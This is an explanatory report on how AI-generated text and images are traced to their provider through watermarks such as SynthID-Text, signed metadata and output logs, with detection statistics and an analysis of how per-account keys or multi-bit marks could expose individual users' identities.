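# Tracing AI outputs and agent actions to their provider, and the risks to anonymity

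## What does it mean to trace an AI output to its provider?

Tracing an AI output means working out which AI system made a text, picture, recording or video, and which company or body, called the provider, offers that system to others. Providers increasingly mark their systems' outputs so that software can recognise them later, and a provider that keeps records can also search those records for a match. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required providers to mark AI output in machine-readable form, with a grace period for older systems that ran until 2 December, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). The marks relate to systems, but a person asked for nearly every one of these outputs, and the marks and records can help someone else find that person.

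### One picture, several questions

On 3 January 2026 US forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. Within twenty minutes of Donald Trump's announcement, an X account with fewer than 80 followers posted a fake picture of Maduro flanked by US forces, and many posts called it the first photo of him in custody. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, ran copies through Google's reverse image search, which flagged some of them as made with Google AI. The flag appears when an image contains SynthID, an invisible mark that several Google products put into the pictures they generate or alter. Other copies got no flag, possibly because people had cropped, filtered or screenshotted them.

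The mark traced the picture only to Google. Full Fact looked for the earliest copy it could find online and reached an X account whose owner claimed to have made the picture with AI. The other details come from the owner's interview with the news agency AFP, published in The Star's *'Never expected this'* (2026). He uses the name Ian Weber and calls himself a Spain-based enthusiast for video art made with AI. He had typed a short prompt into Nano Banana Pro, the image generator inside Google's Gemini, and cropped off the visible Gemini logo before posting. Without the interview, the public would have known only the company's name and an X handle.

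That was nearly enough for a fact-checker, who needed to know whether the picture showed a real event. X would need about as much information to decide on a label. To enforce its own rules, Google would need to know which customer wrote the prompt, and a government that regarded the picture as a crime would want to identify someone it could summon.

A month earlier, a picture had caused more practical damage, with less evidence of where it came from. After a small earthquake in northwest England, a photograph spread online that seemed to show major damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the track, stopped services across the bridge for about an hour and a half while it inspected the structure, delaying 32 trains according to 1News (2025). Engineers could find out whether the bridge was sound by going to look, but anyone who wanted compensation for the delays had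 the harder task of finding out who was responsible for the picture. About two weeks after the earthquake, the law firm CMS reported in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) that the picture's origin was still unverified, that AI was only suspected, and that no formal investigation had begun.

An investigator can know who published an AI output without knowing which tool made it, or the reverse. In January 2026 the White House posted, on its official X account, a photograph altered so that a woman named Levy Armstrong appeared to be crying. The Intercept (2026) uploaded the file to Gemini to find out which tool had made the change. One check indicated that Google AI had probably generated or modified the image, but the tests were inconclusive.

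### How far an identifier can reach

An identifier can have any of five levels of detail. Each level gives different powers to investigators (journalists, fact-checkers, police officers), the platform where the item circulates, and governments.

| What the identifier shows | An investigator can | A platform can | A government can |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system made it | stop treating the item as a record of an event | label it | check whether someone broke a labelling rule |
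| Which provider | ask the right company | send an abuse report to that company | hold the provider to its duties, or demand its records |
| Which model | narrow down when and how someone made the item | spot a wave of items from one tool | press for a fix to that model |
| Which account | connect one customer's outputs to each other | connect posts made under different names | demand the customer's details |
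| Which person | seek an interview, or publish the name | ban the person across accounts | sue, prosecute or persecute |

The top row does not always require a mark. Siwei Lyu, a specialist in digital forensics, told Full Fact that the Maduro picture had odd reflections and textures typical of AI generation. Such clues are weaker evidence than a mark and become rarer as AI systems improve. They also don't show which company to ask, whereas a mark often does. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reported that in July 2026 the fact-checking site Snopes exposed a fake hospital picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell by finding SynthID in the file, without needing to know who had made the picture.

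Knowing which model was involved matters mostly after something has gone wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that this knowledge helps people respond better to harm, and that it is particularly important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Copies of these models circulate on both mainstream hosting sites and dark-web forums. When someone makes a picture on their own computer, there may be no company with a customer list, even if the model can be identified.

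Tracing an output from a model to an account moves from identifying a product to identifying a customer. The account doesn't necessarily identify the person who used it, because people share accounts, lose them to thieves and open them under invented names. Weber also had at least two relevant accounts, one with Google, where he made the picture, and one with X, where he posted it. Full Fact found the X account by ordinary searching, but only Google could have found the Google account.

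The three roles that recur in law and in practice are provider, deployer and user. Google is the provider here. In EU law, as the law firm Cobalt explains it, a deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its professional activity. A newspaper that illustrates an article with a generated picture is a deployer. The user is whoever typed the request. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a leaflet for their neighbours, outside any professional activity, is only a user. They have no duty to mark the leaflet, though it may still contain the provider's mark.

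### What carries the trace, and who holds it

A watermark here means a pattern in the content itself, whether in the choice of words, the values of pixels or the shape of a sound. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method for text. A language model often has several equally good next words and picks among them at random. With watermarking, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the pick. The text looks normal to readers, but someone with the key can later test whether a passage fits the choices the key would have produced.

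The provider normally holds that key and so decides who may check. Companies can share a technique without sharing keys. Anthropic uses a version of Google DeepMind's published method for text, but its key cannot be used to tell whether another company's system wrote a passage. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026, but Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* warns that Gemini can recognise only content from Google's own tools. Someone with an item of unknown origin may therefore have to try one company's detector after another, a problem that *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) had already pointed out. Access also differs by medium. OpenAI runs a public checking page for images and audio, but access to its text detector starts with researchers, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 2026).

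Signed metadata is a short record that the provider attaches to a file and signs cryptographically, so that anyone can verify who issued the record and whether it has been changed since. The common standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and these records are called Content Credentials. Only the issuer holds the signing key, but anyone with a C2PA reader can read the record. It can also hold more information than a watermark usually does. OpenAI's help page mentions the tool that created a file, the time of creation and other details of its history. However, the metadata is easily lost, because screenshots and many uploads and format conversions remove it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this as the reason for using metadata and a watermark together.

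The last carrier is a log that the provider keeps of its system's outputs, which adds nothing to the content or the file. The provider can search the log when someone brings it a suspicious item. The log may store whole outputs or only fingerprints, which are short codes computed so that near-copies of an item get similar codes. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* describes fingerprinting as unfit for high-confidence proof and potentially costly at scale, but useful to a human examiner working through a case by hand. *SoK*, a survey of watermarking by Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), lists several problems with logging everything: it takes a lot of storage and coordination between organisations, it cannot cover open-source models, and the record could expose people's private exchanges with the system.

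That last objection matters most here. A watermark common to all customers identifies only the provider, but a log can easily identify the customer too, because a service with accounts has good reason to store each exchange under the account that made it. Weber could show AFP a screenshot of his own chat with the image generator, including the prompt. Anyone with access to a log of such chats can trace a picture to its prompt and then to the customer without a watermark.

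Watermarks and metadata can also link an output to an account, if the provider designs them to. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a zero-bit watermark, which shows only that it is present, from a multi-bit watermark, which also carries a message. They note that the message might include the model version or user-specific information. How much an outsider can learn therefore depends on what information the provider embeds and what it keeps to itself, rather than on the choice between watermarks and metadata.

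### Anonymous, pseudonymous, unlinkable

Anonymity covers three separate conditions, though people who worry about tracing often treat them as one. A mark can remove one condition without affecting another.

The maker of the bridge picture was anonymous, at least when CMS wrote about it, because the public could not attach any name to the picture, real or invented. Weber is closer to pseudonymous. He acts under a lasting name, so others can recognise him, answer him and hold him to what he said before, whether or not it is his legal name. A pseudonym protects its owner only until someone connects it to the rest of the owner's life.

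Unlinkability means that an observer cannot tell that two items came from the same source. Suppose a nurse uses one chatbot to write two letters, an unsigned complaint about the hospital and a signed letter to the local paper about parking. If both texts carry the same account number, anyone who can read it can match the letters and learn from the signature who wrote the complaint, even if the number contains no name. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) calls an identifier that people reuse everywhere a universal join key, because it lets someone link records across datasets, institutions and years. If both letters instead carry only a mark common to every customer of the chatbot, the mark does not link them to each other, and it shows only that the nurse is one of a very large number of customers.

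### Why a company's name seems safe

People usually regard a provider-only mark as harmless mainly because every customer's output carries the same mark, so it cannot separate one customer from another. Anthropic states that its text watermark "carries no identifying information" and that neither the watermark nor its key would let anyone recover facts about a user, an organisation or a chat. It also says that its signed file records show that Claude was involved but contain nothing about the customer. OpenAI likewise warns on its help page that its checking tool does not identify who created an item.

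These statements are plausible as descriptions of the marks, and even civil-liberties campaigners accept part of the case. *Watermarking & generative AI*, by the digital rights organisation Access Now, treats marks that identify the person as a danger to dissidents and whistleblowers, and calls marks that identify only the model "somewhat less dangerous". Its remaining concern about marks that identify only the model is discrimination, which is a real harm but a different one from exposing the writer. For instance, readers might dismiss a text as a machine's work because a dyslexic writer used ChatGPT to make it clearer.

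The statements leave out everything around the mark. British law on printed leaflets once required both a mark and a record behind it, and the *Newspapers, Printers, and Reading Rooms Repeal Act 1869* preserved both requirements. A printer had to put a name and address on every paper meant for circulation. The penalties were stiff enough that printers petitioned Parliament in 1811, and Hansard, the record of its debates, gives the sum as £20 for every copy that lacked the details. The printer's name told readers nothing about the author. But a printer working for pay also had to keep one copy for six months, write the customer's name and address on it, and show it to any justice of the peace who asked. A justice could therefore find the printer from the imprint and then get the customer's name from the printer's copy.

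A mark that identifies only an AI provider could still expose the people who use its system if the provider's account logs link the output to a customer, much as a printer's imprint could lead to a customer through the copy the printer kept on file. That risk depends on how long providers keep their logs, who can compel them to disclose them, and how many customers share a mark, since a provider with forty customers hides each of them poorly. It also depends on whether marks continue to identify only the provider as companies adopt more keys and laws require more detail.

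## How well can a hidden watermark show which provider made an output?

A text watermark can identify a provider only if a detector can find it and rarely reports it in texts that the provider's system never touched. Both conditions depend on the watermarking mechanism. The most useful mechanism to examine closely is SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that Google has used in Gemini since 2024 and that Anthropic adapted for Claude. OpenAI built a different scheme called textGrain, and *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes another from a team at Meta.

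### Choosing words by tournament

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally using a random number to choose among likely tokens. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains how SynthID-Text makes this choice with a knockout tournament instead. The software draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token enters often and may enter more than once. It then calculates a score for each candidate, called the g-value, from the secret key, the candidate and the few tokens before it. Candidates meet in pairs, the one with the higher g-value advances, and the final winner becomes the next token. Adding rounds strengthens the key's influence on the choice.

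In the fruit example in Science News Explores' *Google now adds watermarks to all its AI-generated content*, the key gives mango a higher score than banana and also gives lychee a high score. Mango still has the best chance of winning because it enters the tournament more often than lychee.

The g-values look random to anyone without the key, but the same key and the same words always produce the same values. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) describes them as coin tosses that give every token in the vocabulary a 0 or 1 with equal probability in each round. The values depend on the preceding words, so mango may beat banana after one phrase and lose to it after another.

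Averaged over all possible keys, each word therefore keeps exactly the chance that the model gave it. Suppose two candidates are drawn, and the model gives mango probability p. Both draws are mango with probability p², in which case mango wins. Mango meets a different word with probability 2p(1 − p) and wins half of those contests, because neither word gets better tosses on average. Its total chance of winning is p² + p(1 − p), which is p. This guarantee covers only single responses. Nemecek and colleagues note that with one fixed key, repeated answers to the same prompt resemble each other more than they otherwise would.

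The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model or the prompt. It splits the text into tokens, recalculates each token's g-value and takes the mean. Text written without the key averages about 0.5 because its words were chosen independently of the g-values. Watermarked text has a higher average because tournament winners tend to have high g-values.

### A one-round example

Suppose the tournament has one round and two candidates, and both draws produce the same word 60% of the time, as happens when one word has a probability of about 72% and another about 28%. When the draws match, the winner's g-value averages 0.5. In the other 40% of cases, the winner has a g-value of 1 unless both candidates scored 0, so it averages 0.75. The overall mean for marked text is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6.

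A gap of 0.1 could be due to chance in a short passage. The blog post *Claude now watermarks its text* gives the usual test, a z-score that divides the gap by the typical size of chance variation, √(1/(4mn)) for n tokens and m rounds. With 200 tokens and one round, that size is about 0.035, so the z-score is about 2.8. Unmarked text scores above 2.33 only 1% of the time, so a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag the average marked passage of this kind. Because individual passages vary around the average, the detector would catch about 70% of them.

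The z-score grows with the square root of the length, so doubling it means going from 200 tokens to 800. Predictable wording is a much bigger problem than short length. If the two candidates match 95% of the time, marked text averages 0.5125 and the z-score for 200 tokens drops to about 0.35, which is indistinguishable from chance. Getting back to 2.8 would take 12,800 tokens. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work that has reached the word "Principia". Only "Mathematica" can follow, so the watermark can't influence the choice.

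Other schemes have the same weakness. Sander and colleagues show that for the method underlying TextSeal, the guaranteed minimum for the detector's average score rises with the text's entropy, which measures how widely the model's probabilities were spread across possible next tokens. Their detector uses a second, smaller model to estimate the entropy at each token and gives high-entropy tokens more weight.

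### What the tests found

Nobody outside the companies can measure how the watermark affects Gemini or Claude, because neither company has released matching outputs with and without it. Nemecek and colleagues therefore tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the setting that leaves each word's probability unchanged, though Anthropic has not disclosed its exact settings.

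Each model answered 500 open-ended questions and attempted 364 programming problems ten times each. Each time, it generated a watermarked answer, an unmarked answer from the same random seed (the number that starts the random choices), and an unmarked answer from a different seed, which served as a control. Unmarked answers from different seeds differ anyway, so the watermark is a concern only if it changes the text more than a new seed does.

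The watermark didn't reduce the quality of prose. Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for another model to predict, changed by 0.3% on both models, while a new seed alone changed it by 1.5% on Llama. In blind comparisons, an AI judge rated most pairs a tie, and the marked answers' overall win rate was 50.1% on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama. Gemma's marked programs passed their tests slightly more often than its unmarked ones, 61.8% against 61.4%. Llama's passed less often, 60.7% against 63.8%, and changing the seed caused no comparable drop, so the watermark may slightly reduce some models' accuracy on code.

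The watermark was harder to detect than to hide. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught 39% of watermarked prose passages that were 200 tokens long, and 56% to 59% of those that were 400 tokens long. Based on the one-round example, we would expect about 70% at 200 tokens, which suggests that the models' real answers left less room for choice than a 72–28 split.

On code, the detector did little better than guessing. Given one watermarked and one unmarked program, it would score the watermarked one higher only 55% of the time on Gemma and 57% on Llama. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could tell them apart. The programs were also short, and on Gemma fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens.

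Other tests have produced better results for prose. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of mean-score detector on longer passages. In *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, Rijo (2026) reported the figures OpenAI has published for its own scheme.

| Scheme | Source | Passage length in tokens | Marked passages caught at a nominal 1% false-positive rate |
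|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, mean score | Nemecek and colleagues | 200 | 39% |
| SynthID-Text, mean score | Nemecek and colleagues | 400 | 56–59% |
| SynthID-Text, mean score | Dao and colleagues | 1,000 | 97.8% |
| textGrain | OpenAI, via Rijo | 200 | about 80% |
| textGrain, rebuilt from OpenAI's technical report | Dao and colleagues | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The table can't be used to rank the schemes, because the tests used different models and prompts. It does suggest that watermarks are much easier to detect in long texts than in short ones. Two hundred tokens are roughly 150 English words, and many emails, reviews and social media posts are shorter than that. Watermarks are even easier to detect in images. Dao and colleagues tested three image watermarks and detected each one in practically every image that carried it.

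Editing weakens a text watermark quickly. Both SynthID-Text and textGrain calculate a token's score from the four tokens before it, so one changed word can spoil the score at its own position and the next four. According to OpenAI's figures, detection falls to 17% once a quarter of the words have changed. The watermark in a long text can survive light corrections, but a thorough rewrite or a translation by other means generally removes it. SynthID-Text therefore works best on people who have no reason to hide which system they used. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), which announced the public version with Google DeepMind, says the scheme is not built to stop motivated adversaries directly.

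### When the false-positive rate is wrong

All these detection rates assume that the detector wrongly flags only 1% of unmarked texts. Dao and colleagues checked this with 1,000 random keys on 12 collections of text and found that the share wrongly flagged was often higher.

One reason is that the 1% rate is an average over all possible keys, whereas a provider picks one key and uses it for everything. Dao and colleagues give an example in which 90% of keys never flag a human text and the other 10% flag one text in ten. The average is still 1%, but a provider that happened to pick one of the bad keys would wrongly claim ten times as many texts as it expected. The mean-score version of SynthID-Text did fairly well on this measure. Its rate averaged about 1%, although on the worst collection about 5% of keys exceeded 1.5%.

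SynthID-Text also has a trained detector, called the Bayesian detector, whose users have to set its threshold on a sample of unmarked text. When Dao and colleagues set it on general web text, the detector worked well on other text of that kind. On Python code, however, every one of the 1,000 keys wrongly flagged more than 1.5% of unmarked programs, and the average key flagged over a third. They suspect that Google uses a version of this detector but could not confirm it.

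Their remedy is to lower the nominal false-positive rate from 1% to 0.0025%, which requires much stronger evidence. At that threshold, no key of the mean-score version had an actual false-positive rate above 1.5% on any collection. The detection rate for 1,000-token passages fell from 97.8% to 93.4%, and it falls more for shorter passages. The remedy does not work for the Bayesian detector, because that detector's error rate is known only for texts like those in the sample.

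### How often a hit is right

Even with a true false-positive rate of 1%, the chance that a hit is correct depends on how many of the texts carry the mark. Suppose an editor checks 10,000 texts with a detector that catches 57% of marked ones, roughly the rate Nemecek and colleagues found at 400 tokens. If one text in ten is marked, the detector correctly flags 570 of the 1,000 marked texts and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 others, so about 86% of hits are correct. If only one text in a hundred is marked, there are 57 correct hits and 99 wrong ones, so about 37% are correct.

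"Marked" here means marked by the one provider whose key the detector holds. Even where AI writes a large share of the texts, a small provider's share may be well under one in a hundred, and most hits for that provider could be wrong. The stricter threshold would greatly reduce the number of wrong hits. On 1,000-token passages with one in a hundred marked, it would give about 93 correct hits and, if the nominal rate held, less than one wrong hit. Judging by its result on Python, the Bayesian detector could be much less reliable. If it wrongly flagged a third of unmarked programs, three out of four hits would be wrong even if one program in ten were marked and the detector caught them all.

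Correctly detecting a watermark doesn't establish who wrote the text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a mark shows only that Claude may have processed the content, and that the words or ideas may have come from someone else. If a person writes an article and has Claude translate it, the translation carries the mark because Claude chose every word. The mark also appears in text from Claude models that customers use through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. If a shop's chatbot runs on Claude, the watermark in its replies identifies Anthropic, but an investigator would need other evidence to identify the shop.

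### One check for every provider

About 190 organisations have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking AI content, which commits them to provide detection. An investigator still has to try their detectors one by one. Nemecek and colleagues point out that each signatory that watermarks text uses its own scheme and keys, and no shared interface exists. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that the variety of marking methods makes it harder for the methods to work together.

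Access to the detectors is also limited. Anthropic offers its text detector as a private preview to eligible organisations such as regulators, police forces and fact-checkers. Google has no public tool for checking text from the models it hosts, according to replies in the developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, and the open-source detector works only for people who run a model with their own keys. The first person to reply said the text carried no watermark, but a correction confirmed that it did.

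A universal system could give each provider a code within one common watermark. Eight bits allow 256 codes, enough for all the signatories. In a multi-bit watermark, the code determines which key or which part of the vocabulary the scheme favours at each step, and the detector tries to recover the code. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* adapts SynthID-Text to carry codes of 16, 32 and 64 bits. The adapted version needs more rounds than the original and performs best with around 100, whereas Hugging Face recommends 20 to 30 key numbers for the original.

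A code that identifies the provider has to fit more information into the same word choices than a mark that only shows it is present, so reading it reliably takes a longer passage. *XMark* (2026) describes a common problem with multi-bit schemes, which is that a decoder given unmarked text can still produce a message that looks real. A shared system would therefore need a separate test for the presence of a mark, or it would regularly name companies that hadn't made the text. Providers would also have to reconcile their ways of splitting text into tokens. Hugging Face notes that models with the same tokenizer can share a SynthID-Text configuration and detector. Without separate codes, however, the detector could not tell those models apart. A code with spare capacity could also hold an account number.

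Alternatively, companies could keep their own schemes while a single service sends each text to all of their detectors. But false positives accumulate as detectors are added. If 20 detectors each have a 1% false-positive rate and make their mistakes independently, the probability that none of them flags an unmarked text is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The other 18% of unmarked texts would be wrongly attributed to at least one company. With 190 detectors, about 85% would be. If the detectors tended to make mistakes on the same texts, fewer texts would be misattributed, but each of those might be attributed to several companies.

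To keep the combined false positive rate at 1%, each of the 20 detectors would need a rate of about 0.05%. In the one-round example, that would cut the detection rate at 200 tokens from about 70% to a little under a third. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) finds the same effect when one detector checks many keys, and proposes reserving some of the tokens for a mark that shows only that the text is watermarked. The limit on false positives then no longer depends on the number of keys. Providers could do the same, using a common mark to show that an AI system wrote the text and individual marks to identify the company. Each mark would have fewer tokens, and the companies would have to agree on the common one.

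Nemecek and colleagues list as an open question what to do with a text that has been through two systems, such as a ChatGPT draft that Claude then polished.

### Blaming the wrong company

A watermark can point to the wrong provider because of an accidental false positive or a deliberate forgery. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes attackers who learn enough about the hidden pattern to write new text that the detector identifies as watermarked. Others change a few words of genuine watermarked text so that it means something different or contains hate speech. The detector still finds the watermark, and the public may blame the provider for words its system never produced.

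Small changes to a watermarked output are hard to rule out, because providers want their watermarks to survive light editing. The detector's mean score can't show whether someone corrected a spelling mistake or inserted the word "not".

Zhao and colleagues suggest that watermarks can help prove whether a model generated harmful content attributed to it. But watermarks can be forged, so finding one does not prove that the provider's system wrote the whole text. A missing watermark proves little either, because editing may have removed it. A company facing a false accusation could defend itself better by searching a log of its real outputs, which would give it a reason to keep records that can identify its customers.

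Hugging Face advises developers to keep each watermark configuration secret because others could otherwise copy the mark. If many providers shared a watermark that relied on the same secret, a leak at one of them could let an outsider put any company's identifying code in an output. Some schemes avoid this by letting anyone check for a mark without being able to create one, but SynthID-Text does not.

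A company's watermark can also spread without forgery. Sander and colleagues found that a model trained on TextSeal-marked outputs picks up a detectable trace of the watermark. Meta presents this as a way to catch competitors who copy a model without permission. But someone tracing a text written by the copy might also find weak evidence that it came from the company whose model was copied.

### Models that anyone can run

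SynthID-Text adds its watermark while the model is choosing words, so it depends on whoever runs the model. On a hosted service, that is the provider or a cloud partner. With an open-weight model, it can be anyone with a suitable computer, and the watermark is optional in Hugging Face's software. Christ, Gunn and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that watermarks of this kind rely on keeping the model's parameters secret, which makes them unsuitable for open-source models. They proposed altering the parameters so that the model's ordinary output carries the watermark.

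Dao and colleagues tested a scheme of this type called GaussMark. It adds small random changes to some of the model's parameters, and the detector checks whether a text is shifted in the direction of those changes. The detector caught 99.4% of marked 1,000-token passages at the nominal 1% rate, and 89.4% at the strict threshold. A developer can therefore technically mark an open-weight model, but only before release, so the method doesn't help with unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

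Even a perfect watermark would identify only the model's developer, not the person running a copy of the model. Someone who wants to avoid being traced can choose an open-weight model without a watermark, so the text that can be traced to a provider will mostly come from customers of hosted services.

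## Can a watermark that names only the provider also single out the user?

A watermark can also single out the user if the provider writes an account number into it, or if the watermark carries no message but the provider gives each account a different secret key. The text reads normally in both cases, and a detector can still report only that the company's system was probably involved. Anyone who also has the provider's list of accounts can identify the customer.

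### An account number in the text

A message of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values, so 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 providers and 30 bits can distinguish about 1.07 billion accounts. A watermark therefore needs only three times as many bits to identify a customer as to identify a provider.

Recent methods can fit that much into a short text. *PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged. Normal sampling in effect lays the possible next tokens side by side on a line from 0 to 1, each as wide as its probability, and takes the token at a random point. PURA instead calculates the point from a secret key and the preceding tokens, then shifts it by an amount that depends on up to three bits of the message. A random point is still random after a shift, so each token keeps its usual chance of selection.

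To read the message, the verifier recalculates the unshifted point, looks at which token appears in the text, and works out which shifts could have led to it. A single token is weak evidence because a wide token is compatible with several shifts, so the verifier adds up the evidence from all the tokens that carried the same bit.

In 200-token texts, PURA's verifier recovered all 30 bits 95.8% of the time and all 36 bits 91.7% of the time, using a smaller model from the same family as the one that wrote the text. With the original model, the figures were 99.0% and 97.2%. The best earlier method of this kind recovered 36 bits only 28.9% of the time. PURA's results look surprisingly good compared with those of Nemecek and colleagues, who could detect SynthID-Text at all in 39% of 200-token passages. But the two teams used different models and prompts, and PURA's verifier runs a language model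 to estimate how much choice there was at each token, which SynthID-Text's detector does not do.

Rewriting a text damages the account number but doesn't necessarily erase it. In a harder test with an 18-bit message and no error correction, the verifier recovered the whole message from 85% of texts after random substitutions at a 10% rate, but from only 9% to 23% after four kinds of rewriting meant to defeat watermarks. Even after the most damaging kind, 78% of the individual bits were correct, rising to 98% in texts of 5,000 tokens. Guo and colleagues point out that partial evidence can narrow down the candidates, which may be enough for an investigator who already has a shortlist.

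These recovery rates apply only to marked text, but a multi-bit decoder can also output a message when given unmarked text. If a provider had a billion accounts and gave each a 30-bit number, about 93% of the possible numbers would belong to a customer, so a random result would usually point to a real person. With 36-bit numbers, only about 1.5% would be assigned. Leaving most numbers unassigned therefore gives some protection against false accusations.

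A watermark in video can carry far more information than one in text. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues for using watermarks in AI oversight, but warns that providers could personalise them to individual users in media like video. It also warns that any tool for identifying a person's content can also be used to surveil that person.

### A separate key for each account

The second route works with a zero-bit watermark. When a customer signs up, the provider generates a random key, records it next to the account, and uses it to watermark everything the system writes for that customer. To trace a text later, the provider scores it against every key to find the one that fits. The link to the customer exists only in the provider's list, so neither the text nor the key contains an account number.

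If each customer has a separate key, a text has to be tested once per customer, and wrong matches accumulate as they do when a text goes through many companies' detectors. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) also notes that false attributions become more likely as the number of users grows. With a million accounts and a false-match rate of 1% per key, an unmarked text would match about 10,000 customers. To keep the chance of any wrong match at about 1%, the rate per key would have to be one in 100 million. With a billion accounts, it would have to be one in 100 billion.

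Such strict thresholds make short texts hard to trace. The one-round tournament in the previous section detected about 70% of marked 200-token passages at a 1% false-positive rate. At a rate of one in 100 million, it would detect well under 1%. To detect 70% again, it would need passages of about 930 tokens, or roughly 700 English words. But multiplying the number of customers by another thousand would raise that length only to about 1,300 tokens, so a huge customer base gives little protection to someone who writes long texts.

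An investigator may not need to search every key. Suppose a company is looking for the source of a 200-token leak, and 50 employees have accounts with the chatbot that wrote it. If the investigator searched only those employees' keys, they could allow a false-positive rate of 0.02% per key, and the same tournament would identify the right account about a quarter of the time.

A detector error rate of one in 100 million is difficult to verify. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) tested 100,000 Wikipedia passages against ten keys, for a million results per method and setting. The false-positive rates were much higher than the usual z-test predicted. The test assumes a normal distribution, which fits short or repetitive texts poorly, and it counts each repeated phrase as new evidence. For one unwatermarked text with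 many repeated tokens, the calculated probability of scoring so high by chance was 10⁻²¹.

Fernandez and colleagues largely fixed the problem by using exact probability distributions and scoring each repeated sequence only once. But a million results are far too few to check a rate of one in 100 million. *Lagrange Interpolation-Based Multi-Bit Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) tested a multi-bit scheme on 6,791 human-written texts, so it could not measure any nonzero rate below about one in 6,800. Within the measurable range, the real rate exceeded the theoretical upper limit in seven of eight settings. A provider searching a million keys would therefore have to rely mostly on theory, in a range where earlier theory has been too optimistic.

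With per-account keys, a customer assigned a bad key can also be wrongly blamed again and again, whereas a bad key shared by all accounts makes the provider wrong about too many texts. In the worst cases that Dao and colleagues found, a key wrongly flagged over 40% of unmarked content.

### What someone with the keys can learn

The most direct test of per-account keys is *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, a position paper by Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026) accepted for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2026. They argue that researchers have concentrated on people who remove or forge watermarks and neglected what an observer can learn by reading watermarks across many outputs. They distinguish two kinds of observer. An internal observer can run the detector for each key and knows which account or organisation each key belongs to. An external observer has no keys,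 detectors or record of who holds each key, and can only study outputs whose source is already known.

Whether an observer is internal depends on what it can access, not on who it works for. A police force becomes an internal observer if the provider gives it the detectors and the list. If the police keep both after the investigation ends and the keys don't change, they can keep attributing the same customers' outputs wherever they find them.

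The internal observer scores the output with every key and picks the account whose key gives the highest score. If that score is below the key's threshold, the observer names nobody. Aremu and colleagues set each threshold so that 1% of outputs made with other keys wrongly passed.

The experiment covered twelve zero-bit methods, nine for text and three for images, including SynthID-Text. The text came from Qwen2.5-14B and the images from Stable Diffusion v2.1, both publicly downloadable. Up to 16 simulated accounts answered the same prompts under different keys, so subject matter could not identify the account. With 16 accounts and 100 test outputs from each, every method attributed at least 96% of outputs to the right account, counting failures to name any account as errors.

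This is strong evidence that a watermark can reveal an identity without containing one. It's weaker evidence about a service with millions of customers. Aremu and colleagues caution that a 1% rate per key is not a 1% rate for the whole search, and they set their thresholds using other accounts' watermarked outputs, not human writing. Their experiment shows how well an observer can sort outputs from 16 accounts, but a provider tracing a text from the internet would often first have to determine whether any of its customers made it.

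### What an outsider can learn

An external observer has to find a pattern without the key. Aremu and colleagues tested this for one text method, KGW, and one image method, Tree-Ring. In KGW, the key and the preceding token split the vocabulary into favoured and disfavoured halves, and the software raises the scores of the favoured tokens before the model generates the next one. For a given key, the same preceding token always produces the same split. One account's texts might therefore use "quick" more often after "a", while another's use "fast" more often. A classifier can learn these small tendencies from thousands of texts.

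The researchers trained classifiers on between 100 and 4,000 labelled outputs per account, then tested them on outputs from new prompts. For KGW with 16 accounts, the classifier named the right one 11.3% of the time with the smallest training set and 73.0% with the largest, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. The right account was among its top three guesses 90.0% of the time. For Tree-Ring images, the classifier's first guess was right 91.0% of the time. The accounts there differed in the shape and size of the hidden pattern as well as in the random key, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

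Two controls show that the classifiers were using the watermarks. Accuracy fell to about the level of guessing when the researchers removed the watermark but kept the account labels, and also when all accounts used the same key. A shared key would stop the watermark from helping to identify real customers, but it would not make them anonymous, because their subjects and habits of phrasing could still identify them.

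Very few people publish 4,000 outputs that an observer can confidently trace to one chatbot account. Someone who posted ten a day would need more than a year to publish that many, though a company's customer-service bot or an automated news site could do so much sooner. The attack also fails if the key changes between the labelled texts and the anonymous one, and nobody has tested it on paraphrased text or edited images.

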